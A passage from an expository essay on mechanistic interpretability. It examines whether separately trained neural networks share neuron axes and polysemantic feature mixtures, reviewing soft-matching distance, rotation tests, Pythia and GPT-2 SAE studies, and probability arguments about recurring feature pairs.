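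Gurnee and colleagues instead matched every neuron to its best counterpart, so several neurons could have the same match. This can be misleading when one network is large. Suppose two networks with three neurons each have nothing in common, and a third network contains copies of all six neurons. With this method, both small networks look identical to the large one, while soft matching gives each of them a score of only 0.5.

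To test whether axes matter, *Soft Matching Distance* gradually rotates one network's layer towards random axes. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers, whether the two image classifiers differed in seed, architecture or training data. Rotation preserves all the information in the layer, so the score should have changed little if the original axes were arbitrary.

Soft matching must pair every neuron, even those with no real counterpart. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) describes a version that can leave some neurons unmatched. One simulation compared a reference network of 100 neurons with two candidates. The first contained all 100 neurons plus 60 pure-noise neurons, and the second contained only 80 of the 100 plus 20 others. Ordinary soft matching rated the second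 candidate as more similar to the reference (0.415 against 0.339), while the partial version rated the first as more similar (0.715 against 0.645).

They then compared two ResNet-18 image classifiers that differed only in seed. Rotation lowered the score in every convolutional layer, even among the best-matched neurons. They also generated the image that most activates each neuron. These images were nearly identical for pairs in the top 10% of matches but looked different for pairs in the bottom 10%. Some neurons therefore seem to recur while others don't, as Gurnee and colleagues also found in language models.

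In language models, the agreement appears to come from training. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares Pythia models trained from different seeds, at five sizes and 29 points during training. Before training, the original axes matched better than rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which is not significantly different from zero. This advantage increased most after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens, and was still growing when training ended.

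*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), by contrast, reports that for the vector that carries information between layers, the axes of separately trained models differ by a rotation that looks completely random. If the rotation were exactly random, the original axes would have no advantage, but a weak preference for certain axes might be hard to notice. This disagreement matters less for neurons behind a nonlinear function, which have a privileged basis.

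### Random mixtures also pass the rotation test

The rotation test has the same weakness as excess correlation, because neurons that got their features at random would pass it easily.

Suppose two layers represent the same 1,000 features with 500 neurons each. Every neuron adds up two equally strong, independent features, and each layer pairs the features at random. If we draw a line for each feature from its neuron in one layer to its neuron in the other, every neuron has two lines, so the lines form closed loops. Keeping every second line in each loop matches each neuron one-to-one with a neuron in the other layer that shares at least one of its features. The soft-matching score is therefore at least 0.5. After a random rotation of one layer, it drops below 0.1.

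The two layers clearly share axes as the test defines them. But two features that share a neuron in the first layer have only a 1 in 999 chance of sharing one in the second, so the expected number of exact matches among the 500 neurons is about 0.5. A lower score after rotation is therefore good evidence that the axes aren't arbitrary, but it isn't evidence that two networks have the same mixtures.

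Some evidence also suggests that networks differ by more than a rotation. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, trained 20 ResNet-18 classifiers from different seeds and split their activations into 36,596 principal components, which are directions chosen by variance. They used regression to predict each component from the activations of the other networks. A small subset was predictable from every network, but most scored close to zero.

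Regression can undo any rotation, so these low scores can't come from the choice of axes. Random mixtures could explain them, since Liu and colleagues' calculation implies that one layer predicts little of another when features far outnumber neurons. Chen and Bonner mention that the components may also be left over from the random starting weights, or that each network may have learned its own strategy.

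### Training networks towards or away from shared axes

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked whether shared axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 image classifiers of two architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. They also trained each network to make one layer either as similar as possible to the same layer in a reference network or as different as possible, as measured by soft matching. For every layer, the networks trained to be similar were significantly more accurate than those trained to be different, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

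Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the idea that privileged axes improve performance in networks with nonlinear functions. But the gap could have other causes. Networks trained towards the reference can learn from its responses. Networks trained away from it can lower their score by rotating their axes, but also by discarding useful information. A good control would train networks towards a rotated copy of the reference layer, which contains the same information along different axes. If the original axes still gave better accuracy, the axes themselves would matter.

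Even that result wouldn't show that there is a single best set of axes. Many mixtures can be equally good, as in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's toy network, even if the neurons' axes are much better than rotated ones.

### Are the shared axes polysemantic?

Most shared axes that researchers have named stand for a single category each. Srivastava and colleagues give faces, places and food as examples from the brain, and note that artificial networks also have neurons selective for one class. These axes are evidence that monosemantic units recur. Brain data from fMRI are also hard to compare with single neurons, because each measured point covers many thousands of neurons.

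*Soft Matching Distance* acknowledges that most hidden units have no obvious interpretation, though they still matter for performance, and presents the lack of labels as an advantage of the measure. Many of these units may be polysemantic, but the score is an average, so we can't tell from it how much they contribute. For example, if 20% of neurons had partners with a correlation of 0.9 and the rest had partners with a correlation of only 0.2, the score would be 0.34, and over half of it would come from the 20%.

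The preferred images that Kapoor and colleagues generated don't settle this either, because they may show only each neuron's strongest feature. Repeating the rotation test on neurons already known to be polysemantic would be more informative.

Khosla and colleagues also found that the shared axes keep the number of active neurons low, which could favor monosemantic neurons. If each axis represents one feature, a lone cat face activates one neuron, but it would activate many if the axes were rotated. However, two features that rarely appear together can share a neuron without increasing the number of active neurons on a typical image. Keeping activity low therefore favors aligning features with neurons, but it doesn't determine which features share one.

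### Unrelated features that overlap in two models

The most direct case against purely random mixing comes from Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*. They studied Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small using public SAEs with 32,768 units for each main part of every layer. GPT-4o-mini described what each unit responds to, and a text-embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors so that similar descriptions could be recognized. They then selected pairs of features by three rules:

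1. The directions of the two features overlap, with a cosine similarity above 0.4.
2. Their descriptions are unrelated, with a similarity below 0.2.
3. A pair in the other model has similar descriptions, with a similarity above 0.5.

This gave 459,229 pairs. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, judged whether the features in each pair might have a less obvious connection, such as belonging to the same theme. At least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of pairs, but both did in only 8.6%. GPT-5-mini found one in 26.8% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 9.5%.

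Gong and colleagues also matched each of 3,800 overlapping pairs with a pair from the same layer whose descriptions were about equally dissimilar but whose directions hardly overlapped. Asked which pair was more closely related, GPT-5-mini chose the overlapping one 64.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.8% to 65.8%). So overlapping features tend to be slightly more related than their descriptions suggest. The researchers also report that overlaps found in the two small models help predict influences on the outputs of larger Llama and Gemma models, though not for every kind of word.

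Gong and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity isn't purely random and that models share a stable organization which people often can't make sense of. Some of the connections are easier to explain. One pair combines playing cards with people who write economic studies, and GPT-5-mini noticed that "Card" is also an author's name. This could be one written word with two meanings, the problem that Ait Hou and Hwa studied. For another pair, "Beethoven" and expressions of frustration, neither language model found a connection. Gong and colleagues suggest that texts about Beethoven often mention his suffering over his deafness. That may be right, but such explanations are easy to think of afterwards.

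The comparison test also makes the result harder to interpret. If the features in a pair are related, their overlap is evidence that the data make certain combinations more likely, but the combination is less clearly polysemantic. The pairs most relevant to polysemanticity are the 72.3% in which neither language model identified a connection, such as "New Guinea" and file compression.

### How many shared pairs would chance give?

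The overlaps within each model are very unlikely to be due to chance. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions between layers, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04. An SAE with 32,768 units has 537 million pairs, and we would expect none to reach 0.4 if the directions were random. But a shared component could be enough to cause such overlaps. If two directions each have 40% of their squared length along the same axis and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity is 0.4.

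It is much less clear that the same pairs overlap in both models. Gong and colleagues don't report how many shared pairs we should expect by chance, and the number could be large. As an invented example, suppose that GPT-2 small has a million overlapping pairs with unrelated descriptions, and that each Pythia feature's description is similar enough to match one in 1,000 GPT-2 features. If both features in a pair must match, two unrelated pairs match with a probability of about 2 in a million. Each overlapping Pythia pair would then match two GPT-2 pairs by chance on average, and 86% would match at least one. If only one GPT-2 feature in 10,000 were similar enough, just 2% would. The number of chance matches therefore depends heavily on how strict the comparison of descriptions is.

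Some of the descriptions are very broad. One shared pair combines "medical and cellular biology" with "patterns of punctuation and formatting", and many units could fit the second description. The matches also don't seem to be one to one. Judging by the annotation figures for each model, about 82% of the 459,229 pairs came from Pythia-70M and 18% from GPT-2 small, so presumably several Pythia pairs often match the same GPT-2 pair.

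A simple control would be to shuffle the descriptions among the features of one model and count the shared pairs again. If the real count were far higher than the shuffled one, that would show that the same combinations overlap in both models. Gong and colleagues withheld their list of shared directions to prevent misuse, but they released their code and the SAEs are public, so others could run this check. Repeating it with new SAEs would also be useful, because SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features.

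The two models differ in seed, size, training data and how they split text. If the pairs do recur, that would be more impressive than recurrence between models that differ only in seed. It would suggest that something common to different collections of text makes some combinations more likely than others. It wouldn't refute incidental polysemanticity, which *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents as compatible with other causes. The data could determine some combinations and the random starting weights the rest.

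### Why recurring pairs don't imply recurring neurons

The overlap between two feature directions doesn't determine which neurons the features share, because rotating both directions together changes the neurons they use but not their overlap. Features can also share a neuron and still fall below the threshold of 0.4. For example, two features that each activate four neurons equally and share one of them have a cosine similarity of 0.25.

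Gong and colleagues estimated the number of features per neuron. After merging features with similar descriptions, they found that over a third of the neurons strongly connected to at least one feature had only one or two features, while a few had more than 500. But they didn't check whether a neuron in one model had the same feature set as a neuron in the other.

Even if pairs of features often shared a neuron in both models, larger sets of features could still rarely recur. Suppose the data limit where features can go, so that each feature of a given neuron lands at random on one of four neurons in a second network. Any two of them then have a 25% chance of sharing a neuron again. This is a very strong preference compared with the earlier example, where 20,000 features landed at random on 4,096 neurons and only about 12 of 49,000 pairs shared a neuron again.

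| Features per neuron (k) | Pairs on the neuron | Expected pairs that recur | Chance that at least one pair recurs | Chance that all k features share a neuron again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 63% | 6% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 91% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 45 | 11 | 100% | 0.0004% |

As a neuron gets more features, more pairs of those features recur in other networks, but the whole set becomes less likely to recur. If five features are assigned at random to four neurons, at least two must share a neuron, but all five share one in only 1 of 256 cases. An exact match is even less likely, because that neuron must also have no other features. A study that counts recurring pairs could therefore find many more of them in highly polysemantic networks, even though hardly any whole neurons recur.

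Counting triples would help to tell whether whole mixtures recur. When two of a neuron's features share a neuron again in the second network, the count would measure how often a third joins them. In the example, that chance is still 25%, so each additional feature makes a full match four times less likely. If networks instead reached the same solution neuron by neuron, as Yamins and Nayebi predict for hard enough tasks, the third feature and all the others would nearly always join the first two.
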